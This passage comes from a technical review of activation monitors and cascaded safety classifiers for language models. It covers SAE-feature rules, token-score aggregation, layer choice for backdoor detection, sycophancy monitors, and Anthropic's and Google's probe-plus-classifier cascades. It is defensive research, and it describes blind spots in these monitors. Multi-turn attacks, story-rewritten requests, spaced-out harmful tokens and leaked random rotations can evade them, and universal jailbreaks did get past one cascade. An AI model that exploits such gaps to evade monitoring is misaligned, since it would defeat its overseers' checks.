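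Loh and Lee tested how much recall varies between queries. They tuned several indexes to an average recall of 0.99 and searched for 100 neighbours per query. Depending on the index and the data, between 5.0% and 19.2% of ordinary queries had recall below 0.99. They also cite an earlier measurement in which an index with an average recall of 0.9 found none of the true neighbours for 4.8% of queries.

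Missing a few neighbours does little harm when the results are interchangeable, as when a chatbot needs some background documents on a topic. Loh and Lee contrast this with the search for illegal copies of an image, where a missed copy keeps circulating. Searching for traces of a break-in is more like searching for illegal copies, because the missed record may be the one that matters.

#### Queries unlike the stored data

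Average recall is also a poor guide to how an index will handle queries that differ from those used for tuning. Without a record of past queries, developers often tune an index on vectors from the collection itself. When Loh and Lee did this and then ran real queries of another kind, such as text descriptions in a search for images, between 51.4% and 99.6% of the queries had recall below 0.99, and between 8.1% and 95.8% had recall below 0.9. With cluster lists on one image collection, the average recall for ten neighbours was 0.37.

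Tuning on 1,000 real queries of the right kind brought the share below 0.99 back to between 4.5% and 18.7% for the indexes that could reach the average target. A team looking for a rare kind of attack usually has fewer than 1,000 examples to tune on. These tests show that an index's advertised recall may not apply, but they used images and ordinary questions, so they don't measure how often an index would miss an attack.

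Sometimes an index is slower on unusual queries rather than less accurate. In *ParlayANN* (2023), graph indexes still reached a recall of 0.8 or more on such queries but ran 12.2 to 19.6 times slower than on other data at the same recall, and the other kinds of index did worse. *VIBE* (2025) includes vectors from the attention calculations inside language models. Two popular graph indexes never reached an average recall of 50% on these vectors, whatever their settings. Indexes of a model's internals could therefore perform poorly in a monitor too, although attention compares two different kinds of vector, while a monitor might compare activations with other activations.

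A changing collection makes the problem worse. Loh and Lee built an index on half of a data set, then updated it five times, each time replacing the oldest fifth or so of its contents with new data. Without retuning, the share of queries below 0.99 rose from 13.5% to 22.3% for an index with cluster lists. A company that adds new logs and deletes old ones every day would have to keep checking its index.

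Their own method, PQR-Search, guarantees that each query will reach a chosen recall with a chosen probability. It randomly rotates all the vectors, stores a short binary code for each, and uses the codes to rule out vectors even in clusters that an ordinary search would ignore. In 4,176,000 trials, it missed its target 45 times. It took about 2.5 times as long per query as a tuned HNSW index. The guarantee holds only while the rotation stays secret, because someone who knows it can construct queries that always fail. The rotation must therefore be kept from any attacker who can influence what the monitor searches for.

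### Boxes and patterns in small networks

Since at least 2018, researchers have built monitors that record which regions of activation space a neural network occupies on its training data and raise a warning when a new activation lies outside them.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduce each neuron in a layer to one bit, 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. A layer of four neurons might give the pattern 1011. Their monitor stores the patterns that occurred in training for each class of input, and warns when a new input produces a pattern outside the set. A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns, so even normal inputs often produce new ones. To allow for this, the monitor can also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in a few bits. It keeps the set in a binary decision diagram, a graph that saves space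 by storing shared parts of the patterns once. In practice these diagrams can handle about 200 neurons, so in larger layers the monitor has to watch a selection.

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) replaced the patterns with minimum and maximum values, like those a log index keeps for each block. The method runs a trained image classifier on its training data, groups the activations for each class into clusters, and stores the range of every neuron in each cluster, which together form a box. In the paper's two-neuron example, the box for one class runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. If the network assigns an image to this class but its activation is outside the box, as (0.2, 0.3) is, the monitor warns that the image may belong to no known class.

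They tested the method on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, small photographs and German traffic signs. In each test they trained the network on some of the classes and used the others as novelties. The check took less than a millisecond per image. With the digits, building boxes for four layers took 8 seconds on average, while storing patterns for a single 40-neuron layer took 48 seconds. The pattern method ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. Balls did badly here because a ball has the same radius in every direction, while neurons have very different ranges.

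An activation outside every box is unlike the training data, but it isn't necessarily harmful. Boxes also cover combinations of values that never occurred in training, so an unfamiliar activation can still fall inside one. A monitor that used the boxes to decide what to check would skip any harmful input whose activations fall inside a box.

Boxes would also be hard to scale to a language model. Suppose each of 3,584 ranges covered 99.9% of new, normal values. If the values varied independently, only about 3% of normal tokens would fall inside all the ranges, and the monitor would flag the other 97%. Real activations are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but the monitor would still need wider ranges, which would also let in more novelties.

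Later work refined both methods. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses several bits per neuron to record which interval its value falls into, and adds a safety margin. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) also builds boxes around activations that led to wrong answers. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes monitors that count the bits in which two patterns differ instead of using the decision diagram.

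*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that learns a decision tree from a network's activations. Each branching point compares one neuron's activation with a threshold, and each path through the tree becomes a rule that predicts, for example, whether the network's answer is correct. An earlier version checked these rules one by one. Following the tree instead took 69.59% less time on average in tests with small networks, because each comparison rules out every rule on the other branch.

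They also tried the tool on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using 497 images and 263,168 activation values per image. The rule for wrong answers raised no false alarms on the training images but caught only 8.16% of the wrong answers on new ones. With so many values and so few images, a tree can easily find thresholds that separate the training examples by chance.

### Live activations in language models

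A brief search found no published monitor for large language models that uses a spatial index on live activations. The closest methods look up similar examples in a stored collection, apparently without an index.

One of them, kNNGuard, stores only 100 labelled prompts, half allowed and half forbidden. It compares the activations for a new prompt's last token with all 100 and scores the prompt's risk from the labels of the closest ones. An index would save almost no computation here. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) uses a much larger collection of about 65,000 prompts to detect jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections. The paper's description of the method doesn't mention a tree or graph index either.

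Even at that size, a full scan is affordable if it happens once per prompt. For images, their detector for the open model Gemma-3-4b compares 17 layers with 2,560 numbers each, so one scan takes about

65,000 × 2,560 × 17 ≈ 2.8 billion multiplications.

By the usual rule of thumb, the model itself needs about four trillion multiplications for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The scan still took about a second because it ran on an ordinary processor. Azov and colleagues found that compressing each list to 64 numbers cut this to less than 50 milliseconds with nearly the same accuracy. An index could be worth having for a monitor that repeats the full scan at every token, since this would add 2.8 billion multiplications to the four billion the model needs for each token.

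Both systems also had trouble with unfamiliar inputs. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested kNNGuard's activation score on harmful content using AUROC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random harmful input above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). With stored examples of at most 256 tokens, AUROC fell from 0.742 on short inputs to 0.554 on inputs of more than 1,000 tokens. Using longer stored examples and taking readings at every 256th token raised it to 0.828. The Gemma version of SALLIE missed all 140 prompt injections from one source, which arrived as text in images, while the version for another model, Phi-3.5, caught them all.

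kNNGuard compared the long inputs with every stored example and still did badly, because the closest examples had little to do with the input. A perfect index would have returned the same examples faster, and an approximate one could have added misses of its own.

Indexing live activations is therefore a proposal for now. A monitor could arrange its detectors in groups, compute the upper limit for each group as the model produces a token, and check only the groups that the limit can't rule out. This would catch everything the full set of detectors would catch, but it would save computation only if the detectors in each group were close together. Alternatively, the monitor could check just the ten groups whose centres score highest, which guarantees a saving but may miss detectors that would have fired. Graphics processors can apply thousands of detectors in one matrix multiplication, whereas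 a tree search has to wait for each result before it can choose the next branch. So skipping 90% of the multiplications may save far less than 90% of the time.

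## Reading only selected features, layers and tokens inside the model

A tree search has to choose again at every token which detectors to skip. A simpler method is to choose SAE features, layers and tokens once, before deployment, and have the monitor read only those. GateWatch, the system behind the earlier spam example, works this way. This saves a lot of computation because an SAE's encoder, the part that turns an activation into feature values, has a separate row of weights for each feature. To get one feature's value, the monitor multiplies the activation by that feature's row and adds a constant. A monitor that uses four of the 16,384 features at a layer can therefore compute only those four.

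### How GateWatch picks its features

Spanioli and David reduce each feature value to a firing bit, which is 1 if the value is above a threshold that comes with the SAE and 0 otherwise. A text of 500 tokens has 500 firing bits per feature, and GateWatch condenses them with three token rules:

- LAST is 1 if the feature fires on the final token.
- ANY is 1 if it fires on at least one token.
- COUNT2 is 1 if it fires on at least two tokens.

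In "Get your free prize", the offer feature fires twice, the second time on the last token, so all three of its bits are 1. The address feature fires only on "your", so its ANY bit is 1 and the other two are 0.

With 42 layers, 16,384 features per layer and three token rules, every text has about two million such bits. GateWatch ranks them on labelled examples by their firing asymmetry,

r = |P(bit = 1 given a positive example) − P(bit = 1 given a negative example)|.

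If a bit is 1 for 70% of spam and 5% of ordinary mail, its asymmetry is 0.65. A bit that is 1 for half of each has an asymmetry of 0 and ranks last.

GateWatch keeps the top few bits and looks for a small logical rule that combines them with AND, OR, NOT and XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The spam rule is ANY(offer) AND NOT LAST(address). GateWatch looks for rules by converting a trained classifier into a circuit with chip-design tools and pruning it, by searching through possible formulas, and by training a network of adjustable logic gates. It keeps whichever rule is most accurate on separate validation examples. A rule with five two-input gates has at most six inputs, and six bits have 64 possible combinations, so GateWatch can store the rule as a table of 64 answers.

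Before the model starts serving users, GateWatch lists the features that all its rules need, removes duplicates and loads only those encoder rows. If 100 rules use the offer feature, it computes that feature once. As each layer runs, GateWatch computes the features it needs from that layer and updates their bits, so it doesn't have to store the activations. The average rule uses 3.8 features, which takes

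3.8 × 3,584 ≈ 14,000 multiplications per token,

compared with the 59 million mentioned earlier for a complete SAE at one layer.

### What four features can do

Spanioli and David tested GateWatch with Gemma-2-9B on 24 yes-or-no classification tasks, including spam, toxicity, grammar and whether two sentences mean the same thing. Nearly all had 924 training examples. The table compares a version of GateWatch limited to five gates against two ordinary probes.

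| Probe | What it reads | Mean accuracy | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GateWatch | 3.8 features on average, from any layer and token | 80.49% | 26.3 KiB |
| SAE probe | 16,384 features at layer 20, last token | 81.66% | 115,261 KiB |
| Logistic regression | Raw activation at layer 20, last token | 83.76% | 112.6 KiB |

The 1.17-point gap between GateWatch and the SAE probe could be due to chance. The memory comparison overstates how much the SAE probe needs. It uses 265 features on average, and loading only those rows would take about 1.8 MiB, which is 71 times GateWatch's memory instead of 4,380 times. Logistic regression on the raw activation was more accurate than both and needs only about four times GateWatch's memory. GateWatch's main advantage over this simple probe is therefore that people can read its rules.

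Even that advantage is uncertain. One rule, which judges whether a sentence is grammatical, uses a feature automatically described as "legal terms and references to evidence and legal concepts". Either the description is wrong or the rule relies on a pattern that has little to do with grammar. The accuracy figures can also be misleading. GateWatch scored 98.84% at recognising AI-generated text, but 98.8% of the test examples belonged to one class, so a rule that always chose that class would have done about as well.

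GateWatch also had an advantage in this comparison, because it could use every layer and token while the other probes read only one layer and one token. When Spanioli and David restricted it to layer 20 and the last token, its accuracy fell to 74.02%, 7.64 points below the SAE probe. Access to the other layers raised it to 78.54%, and the ANY and COUNT2 rules brought it to 80.49%. A monitor that keeps very few features apparently has to search many layers and tokens for them.

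The average also combines two kinds of task on which the results differed. On 13 tasks where the answer depends on which concepts appear in the text, such as spam and sentiment, GateWatch beat the SAE probe by 2.57 points. On 11 tasks about relations between sentences or ideas, it was 5.58 points behind. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same concepts, so bits that record only which concepts occurred can't distinguish them. Many safety questions also depend on relations. For example, whether an agent may send the payroll file to Bob depends on how Bob is related to the file, but features for salaries and emails would fire whether or not he is allowed to have it.

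In a load test on one graphics processor, Gemma kept 97% to 98% of its normal throughput with 1,000 GateWatch rules running. With 1,000 larger probes that read all layers and tokens, it kept 66% to 81%. But only 48 of the GateWatch rules were real. The others had the same structure with randomly chosen features, so the test doesn't show whether 1,000 useful rules exist. All the accuracy figures come from fixed collections of labelled text, and nobody has yet shown how well GateWatch detects harmful actions by working agents.

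### When different inputs become identical

Dropping features can make two inputs with opposite labels look identical. Suppose eight bits describe a harmful prompt as 01010011 and a harmless one as 01010000. If the monitor keeps only the first four bits, both prompts become 0101, and any rule that flags one also flags the other. Spanioli and David call this a collision. They counted collisions in an early version of GateWatch that recognised sad tweets by reading only the last token.

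| Bits kept | Examples that share a pattern with an opposite label | Test examples whose pattern occurred in training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.08% | not reported |
| 16 | 51.70% | 53.63% |
| 32 | 7.68% | 13.29% |
| 64 | 1.64% | 8.07% |
| 128 | 0.20% | 6.78% |

A collision rate of 95% does not mean that 95% of the answers are wrong. If 90 sad tweets and 10 others share a pattern, all 100 count as collisions, but a rule that labels the pattern "sad" is right about 90 of them. With n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples in each pattern, the best possible accuracy is

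(1/N) Σ max(n₀, n₁),

where N is the total number of examples and the sum runs over all patterns.

This limit is a poor guide when the important events are rare. Suppose one harmful prompt shares its pattern with 10,000 harmless ones. The most accurate rule labels the whole pattern harmless and is right more than 99.99% of the time, but it misses the harmful prompt. The monitor can catch that prompt only by sending all 10,001 to the full check. Collisions force a choice between lower recall and more false alarms that no rule using the same bits can avoid. In the main tests, logistic regression, a decision tree and two other classifiers given the same features as GateWatch's rules were between 80.39% and 80.61% accurate, almost the same as the rules.

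Keeping 128 bits nearly eliminates collisions, because almost every tweet then has its own pattern. The drawback is that only 6.78% of the test tweets had a pattern that also occurred in training, so a classifier has to generalise from similar patterns. A small selection of features can even help when there are few training examples. On this task, the final version of GateWatch scored 68.14%, compared with 58.10% for the probe with all 16,384 features.

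The ranking can also discard bits that a rule needs. Suppose a request is harmful when exactly one of two bits is 1, and each bit is 1 in half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. Together the bits identify every harmful request, but each has an asymmetry of 0, so GateWatch discards both before it looks for a rule.

### The same features every time, or the strongest ones on each token

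A monitor could keep whichever features are strongest on the current token instead of using a fixed list. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) compared the two approaches by labelling every token of a response with one of seven business topics, such as legal or healthcare. They used SAEs at the last ten layers of Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and kept 150 of the 16,384 features at each layer.

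They passed these features to three kinds of small network. A GRU updates a running summary at every token, a ConvNeXt network processes a window of recent tokens, and a Transformer can use all the earlier tokens. The table gives macro-F1 scores for the larger Gemma model. Macro-F1 accounts for both missed and wrong labels, counts all topics equally and has a maximum of 100.

| Features | GRU | ConvNeXt | Transformer |
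|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, strongest overall in training | 87.4 | 92.4 | 91.8 |
| Fixed, most different between topics | 96.4 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
| Strongest on each token | 92.4 | 97.1 | 94.0 |
| Raw activations, no SAE | 96.3 | 97.5 | 94.9 |

How the features were chosen mattered more than whether the list was fixed. Features that are strong everywhere may not help distinguish topics. When the larger Gemma model wrote its own responses, the GRU assigned 69.4% of the tokens to a topic the user had asked about when given the strongest features overall, and 95.3% when given the features that differed most between topics.

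Only the fixed list saves much computation. It needs 1,500 encoder rows with 3.84 million weights, while the ten complete SAEs have 839 million (about half of them in the decoders, which a monitor doesn't use). With per-token selection, the monitor has to compute every feature to find the strongest ones. It also needs a larger detector, because the selected features vary between tokens. The GRU had about 42.5 million parameters with per-token selection and 2.1 million with a fixed list.

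Per-token selection doesn't guarantee that a monitor will notice unfamiliar text, even though it isn't limited to features chosen beforehand and takes more computation. Mallagundla and Patel tested this by inserting jokes and small talk into the responses. These passages fitted none of the seven topics, and the detectors mostly labelled them as news. A monitor could still notice them if the detector was less confident about them than about ordinary text. With per-token features, the GRU and the Transformer were usually less confident, but the ConvNeXt network's confidence barely distinguished the inserted passages from ordinary text, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.51 on the two Gemma models. With one of the fixed lists chosen by topic, all three networks reached at least 0.80 on both models.

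These conversations were synthetic, and each topic appeared in more than a third of them. Rare attacks provide far fewer labelled examples for choosing features, and there is no basis for selecting a feature that matters only for some future attack.

### From token scores to one verdict

A probe that reads every token produces thousands of scores, and the monitor has to turn them into a single verdict. The simplest method takes their mean, which works badly when the harmful part is short. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which 10 score 5 and the other 9,990 score −1, and the monitor raises an alarm when the result is above 0. The mean is

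(10 × 5 − 9,990 × 1) / 10,000 = −0.994,

almost the same as the −1 of a completely harmless prompt. About 1,667 tokens would have to score 5 before the mean rose above 0. The maximum is 5, however long the rest of the prompt is.

Kramár and colleagues designed a probe called MultiMax around this idea. A small network transforms each token's activation, and several "heads", each with its own learned weights, score the result. MultiMax takes the highest score for each head and adds them up:

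score = Σ_h max_j (**v**_h · **y**_j),

where **y**_j is the transformed activation for token j and **v**_h contains the weights of head h. Ten harmful tokens have the same effect on this score in a short prompt as in a long one.

When a monitor uses the maximum score across tokens, a single stray token can cause a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt would trigger an alarm 0.1% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 59% of the time at 900,000 tokens.

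A rolling-window probe computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. With equal weights, ten adjacent tokens that score 5 give an average of 5, while one stray token that scores 5 among nine that score −1 gives only −0.4, so the monitor ignores it. But if ten harmful tokens that each score 5 are so far apart that no window contains more than one, the highest average is also −0.4, and the monitor misses them.

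Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts only. For the long tests, they added code from public repositories to the requests, placing the attack request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

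| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of a linear probe's scores | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention, a learned weighted average over the whole prompt | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling windows | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The linear probe with a mean missed only 13.69% of short attacks, so a test on short prompts would not have revealed that it was almost useless on long ones. MultiMax caught nearly all the long attacks, but on a million harmless long prompts it would raise about 77,600 false alarms, compared with 12,300 for rolling windows. Part of the difference may come from the thresholds, which Kramár and colleagues set using short prompts. A higher threshold for longer prompts might reduce MultiMax's false alarms, but it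 would also miss some more attacks. Training on long prompts also worked well but made training 22 times as expensive.

The same rolling-window probe still missed 26.25% of attacks that built up over several turns of a conversation and 42.46% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. In the multi-turn attacks, no run of ten tokens has to look harmful by itself. Kramár and colleagues chose this probe for further experiments, including some in which a language model judges the uncertain cases.

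GateWatch's ANY rule is also a maximum, since a single firing sets the bit to 1. If a feature fires by accident on one token in 10,000, its ANY bit will be 1 for about 63% of harmless texts with 10,000 tokens, and for practically all with 900,000. COUNT2 has the same problem, but only on longer texts. Many of GateWatch's 24 tasks used short texts such as tweets and headlines, so its results give little idea of how the rules would perform on an agent's log.

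### Which layers to read

Many probes read one layer, often near the middle of the model. The features GateWatch selected suggest that useful information is more widely spread. Across 120 rules, it selected 527 features from 40 of the 42 layers. Only 2.7% of those features came from layer 20, which the ordinary probes used.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, by Min, Pham and Sun (2026), gives a more direct comparison. Their monitor looks at how the activation changes from each layer to the next, at the last token of the prompt. If **h**_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, the change is

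**δ**_ℓ = **h**_(ℓ+1) − **h**_ℓ.

The monitor compares each number in **δ**_ℓ with its mean and spread on 200 harmless examples, and combines the differences into one anomaly score per layer. It then combines the layers' scores, accounting for how they normally vary together. If the combined score is above a threshold, the system returns a safe message instead of an answer.

Min and colleagues tested the monitor on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model is trained to show when the prompt contains a trigger. They used seven kinds of attack, each with two harmful behaviours, in four models. They also built a version of the monitor that reads only the third layer from the end.

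| Model | Attacks missed, one layer | Attacks missed, all layers | False alarms, one layer | False alarms, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.7% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 0.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

The single-layer monitor did slightly better than the one that read every layer on Gemma-2-9B, where signs of a backdoor usually appear in late layers, but much worse on Qwen2.5-7B, where they often appear earlier. The single-layer monitor missed one backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B 70% of the time, while the other monitor always caught it. Testing the single-layer monitor only on Gemma would not have revealed this weakness.

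The best layer to monitor also depended on the threat. Jailbreaks caused the largest anomalies in roughly the first six layers, while prompt injections caused theirs in the middle layers. Min and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that a layer chosen to detect one kind of attack may work poorly for another.

Combining all the layers can also weaken a signal, as averaging over tokens does. For one backdoor in Llama-3-8B, the monitor that combined all the layers missed 30% of attacks, while the single-layer version missed 0.5%. A monitor could raise an alarm when any one layer is unusual enough, but with dozens of layers that would bring back the false alarms that come from taking a maximum.

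Saving computation is not a strong reason to read only one layer. Min and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 0.1%, partly because their monitor reads only one token. In the GateWatch load test, 1,000 logistic regression probes were spread over all 42 layers. Throughput was 95.2% of normal when the probes processed each layer immediately, and 92.3% when the software stored the activations until the end. False alarms are a bigger obstacle. As a relevance test, Min and colleagues' monitor would send about one harmless prompt in seven to the full check. It also decides before the model writes its first word, so it can't detect anything that goes wrong later in the answer.

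### How much of the original computation a monitor needs

The narrowest reading of a model's internal state is a single number. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested one such number on a sycophancy task. Four models read anecdotes from online forums and judged whether the writer was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at an answer. The test included only cases where the model gave the hinted answer, and the monitor had to detect whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

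The number was the logit margin,

log P(other answer) − log P(hinted answer),

which shows how strongly the model preferred the answer it gave. A weak preference suggests that the hint made the difference. The margin had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the model. More elaborate monitors, which added small trained adjustments to the model and could use everything it had computed about the conversation, reached 0.96 to 0.98.

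Using the margin alone instead of a full monitor loses little performance on average in these figures, but it can lose much more on difficult cases. For some anecdotes, rewording the text changed whether the hint mattered, and the margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on those cases than on the others. The full monitors also did worse there but kept the highest average scores.

Oldfield and colleagues also trained monitors that never used the original computation. They reran the model on a changed version of the conversation, and the monitor had to predict what happened in the original run. The AUROC was 0.95 to 0.97 when the rerun kept the wording but changed the chat format, and 0.87 to 0.91 when it paraphrased the text. Monitors that used the original computation beat the best of these alternatives by at most 0.014. Replaying the same text gave nearly the same results as using the original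 computation.

A company that stores only the text may therefore lose little accuracy by rerunning the model to recover the activations. It could read a few features during the original run and rerun only the conversations that look suspicious. But the experiments used questions with two possible answers and no written reasoning, and every trained monitor could use the whole conversation. The results therefore don't show how much accuracy a monitor would lose if it read only a few layers or tokens when checking a long agent log.

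## Cheap screens that decide what gets an expensive check

A company that reads a few features during the original run and reruns only the suspicious conversations is using a cascade. In a cascade, a check that takes little computation, called a screen, decides which conversations are relevant enough for a check that takes more. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, describe cascades that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI use on their customers' traffic. Both authors work for a chip company that wants to sell hardware for such checks, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also published their own measurements.

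### One threshold or two

The simplest cascade has one threshold. The screen scores every session, and the second check examines only the sessions that score above the threshold. If the screen costs c₁ per session, the second check costs c₂, and the screen passes on a share e of the traffic (the escalation rate), the average cost per session is

c₁ + e·c₂.

The cascade catches a harmful session only if the screen escalates it and the second check then flags it, so

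recall = r₁·r₂,

where r₁ is the share of harmful sessions that the screen escalates, and r₂ is the share of those escalated sessions that the second check flags.

With two thresholds, the screen also decides the clearest harmful cases alone. Kramár and colleagues use this design with a probe and a language model. If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the cascade treats the prompt as harmless. If the score is at or above the upper threshold, it treats the prompt as harmful. The language model decides everything in between. The cost formula stays the same, with e as the share of traffic between the thresholds, and recall becomes

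a + m·r₂,

where a is the share of harmful prompts above the upper threshold, m is the share between the thresholds, and r₂ is the language model's recall on that middle group. When attacks are rare, the upper threshold saves little computation because few prompts score that high. Its main effect is that the probe can flag an attack that the language model would have missed, though its false alarms also go through without a second opinion.

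### A million sessions

Suppose a one-threshold cascade monitors 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. The screen escalates 5.5% of the traffic, r₁ is 95% and r₂ is 90%.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Screen discards | 5 | 944,995 |
| Screen escalates | 95 | 54,905 |
| Second check flags | 85.5 on average | depends on its false positive rate |

The screen misses 5 of the 100 harmful sessions and the second check misses another 9.5 on average, so the two together catch 85.5. If the second check uses 100 times as much compute as the screen, the cascade uses 1 + 0.055 × 100 = 6.5 units per session, compared with 100 for running the second check on every session.

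Lowering the threshold to escalate 10% of the traffic instead of 5.5% would recover some of the five harmful sessions that the screen missed, but it would also add 45,000 full checks. At one cent per check, each recovered session would cost at least $90, which might be worth paying to catch a bioweapons request but not to catch spam.

A team can estimate the second check's 90% recall by labelling a sample of escalated sessions, but that sample excludes the harmful sessions the screen missed, so the figure doesn't measure the recall of the whole cascade. If a worse screen escalated only the 50 most blatant of 100 harmful sessions and the second check caught 49 of them, r₂ would be 98%, while the cascade would catch 49%. Making a screen escalate fewer sessions can even raise r₂, because the second check no longer receives the difficult cases.

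Measuring the second check on all 100 harmful sessions can mislead in another way. Suppose it would catch 90 of them on its own. Multiplying 95% by 90% gives 85.5%, but this is right only if the two checks' errors are unrelated. If the five sessions the screen loses are among the ten the second check would miss anyway, the cascade catches 90. If the second check would have caught all five, the cascade catches 85. So when the second check alone makes the final decision, the cascade catches more if the screen misses the same sessions as the second check, but it can never catch more than the second check would by itself.

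### Anthropic's two cascades

Cunningham and colleagues built two cascades to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first used two language models as classifiers. The screen was an internal model about a third the size and cost of the second check, which was a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task. They set the screen's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test collections, and at that threshold the screen escalated about 10% of the traffic.

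If the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433.

The screen accounts for 0.333/0.433 of this, or 77%, which matches the share in the paper. By the same formula, even if the screen never escalated anything, the cascade would still use a third as much compute as running the second classifier on all traffic. The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier it replaced, but a newer and more efficient second classifier had already cut compute threefold.

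The production version replaces the screen with a linear probe that reads activations from the model it guards, Claude Sonnet 4.5. This takes little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate language model with four billion parameters. The probe scores every exchange as Claude writes its answer and escalates about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

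They tested this version for a month, starting in December 2025, in a shadow deployment, where a system scores real traffic without acting on it. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. In a million exchanges, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the full system would refuse 500. Refusing everything the probe flagged would produce 110 times as many refusals.

#### What the 3.5% refers to

The paper gives the production system's "relative compute overhead" as 3.5%. That percentage is relative to the compute used by Anthropic's previous classifier system, which the table below sets at 100%, not to the compute used to run Claude.

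| System | Relative cost | Refusals on real traffic | Attack attempts by testers | High-risk attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Single classifier for prompt and answer | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The other compute figures in the paper fit this reading. The production system uses about 1/40 as much compute as the single classifier (150/3.5 ≈ 43) and about 1/8 as much as the first cascade (27.8/3.5 ≈ 8). The formula for compute also gives about 3.5. If the first cascade uses 0.433 times as much compute as its second classifier would on all traffic, that classifier would use 27.8/0.433 ≈ 64 on this scale. Running it on 5.5% of the traffic uses 0.055 × 64 ≈ 3.5, and the probe adds almost nothing.

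Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite an Anthropic estimate that the added computation is roughly 1% of Claude's own on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Taking 3.5% of the original classifiers' 23% overhead gives about 0.8%. The two estimates involve different models, so only rough agreement should be expected.

#### How well the cheaper system resisted attacks

The last column of the table counts attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Anthropic paid outside testers to look for these attacks. The tests are useful because they cover the whole cascade, so they include misses at either stage.

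The production system had the lowest rate of successful attacks per attempt, but that rate is based on a single discovery. If its true rate were the same as the two-classifier cascade's, we would expect 1.7 discoveries in 198,000 attempts, and the testers would find one or none about half the time. Even at the previous system's rate, they would find so few about 12% of the time. Both calculations assume that discoveries are independent. The results give no sign that the large saving weakened the defence, but they can't show that the production system is stronger than the first cascade.

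No paid tester found an attack that got past the two-classifier cascade on all eight questions, but experts outside the testing programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Google's cascade for cyberattack requests

Kramár and colleagues combined their rolling-window probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, sending Flash only the prompts whose probe scores fell between two thresholds. At its best setting, the cascade sent about 8% of inputs to Flash and had a slightly lower error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

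These figures aren't quite consistent. If every check cost the same, consulting Flash on 8% of inputs would cost about a twelfth as much as using it on everything. An appendix gives the share as about 3% for the same setting, which would still cost about a thirty-third as much. Test prompts ranged from under 10,000 tokens to nearly a million, so the ones that reached Flash may have been shorter than average. In the cost formula, c₂ has to be the average cost of running the second check on the sessions that reach it, which can differ a lot from the average over all traffic.

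There is good evidence that the cascade performs about as well as Flash for much less money, but only weak evidence that it performs better, despite the claim of a lower error. The error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, so a cascade can score better than Flash without catching more attacks. Flash alone had an error of 2.04% and the probe alone 2.64%. Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars overlap at most settings, and they chose the best setting using the test data.

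As the second check, Flash gave better results than the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending, even though the comparison ignored the cost of Pro's written reasoning. Sending more prompts to the language model increased the error beyond the best setting.

The separate results for the probe and Flash suggest why. The table shows how many attacks each missed when it worked alone.

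| Kind of attack | Rolling-window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Requests hidden in long prompts | 3.03% | 6.06% |
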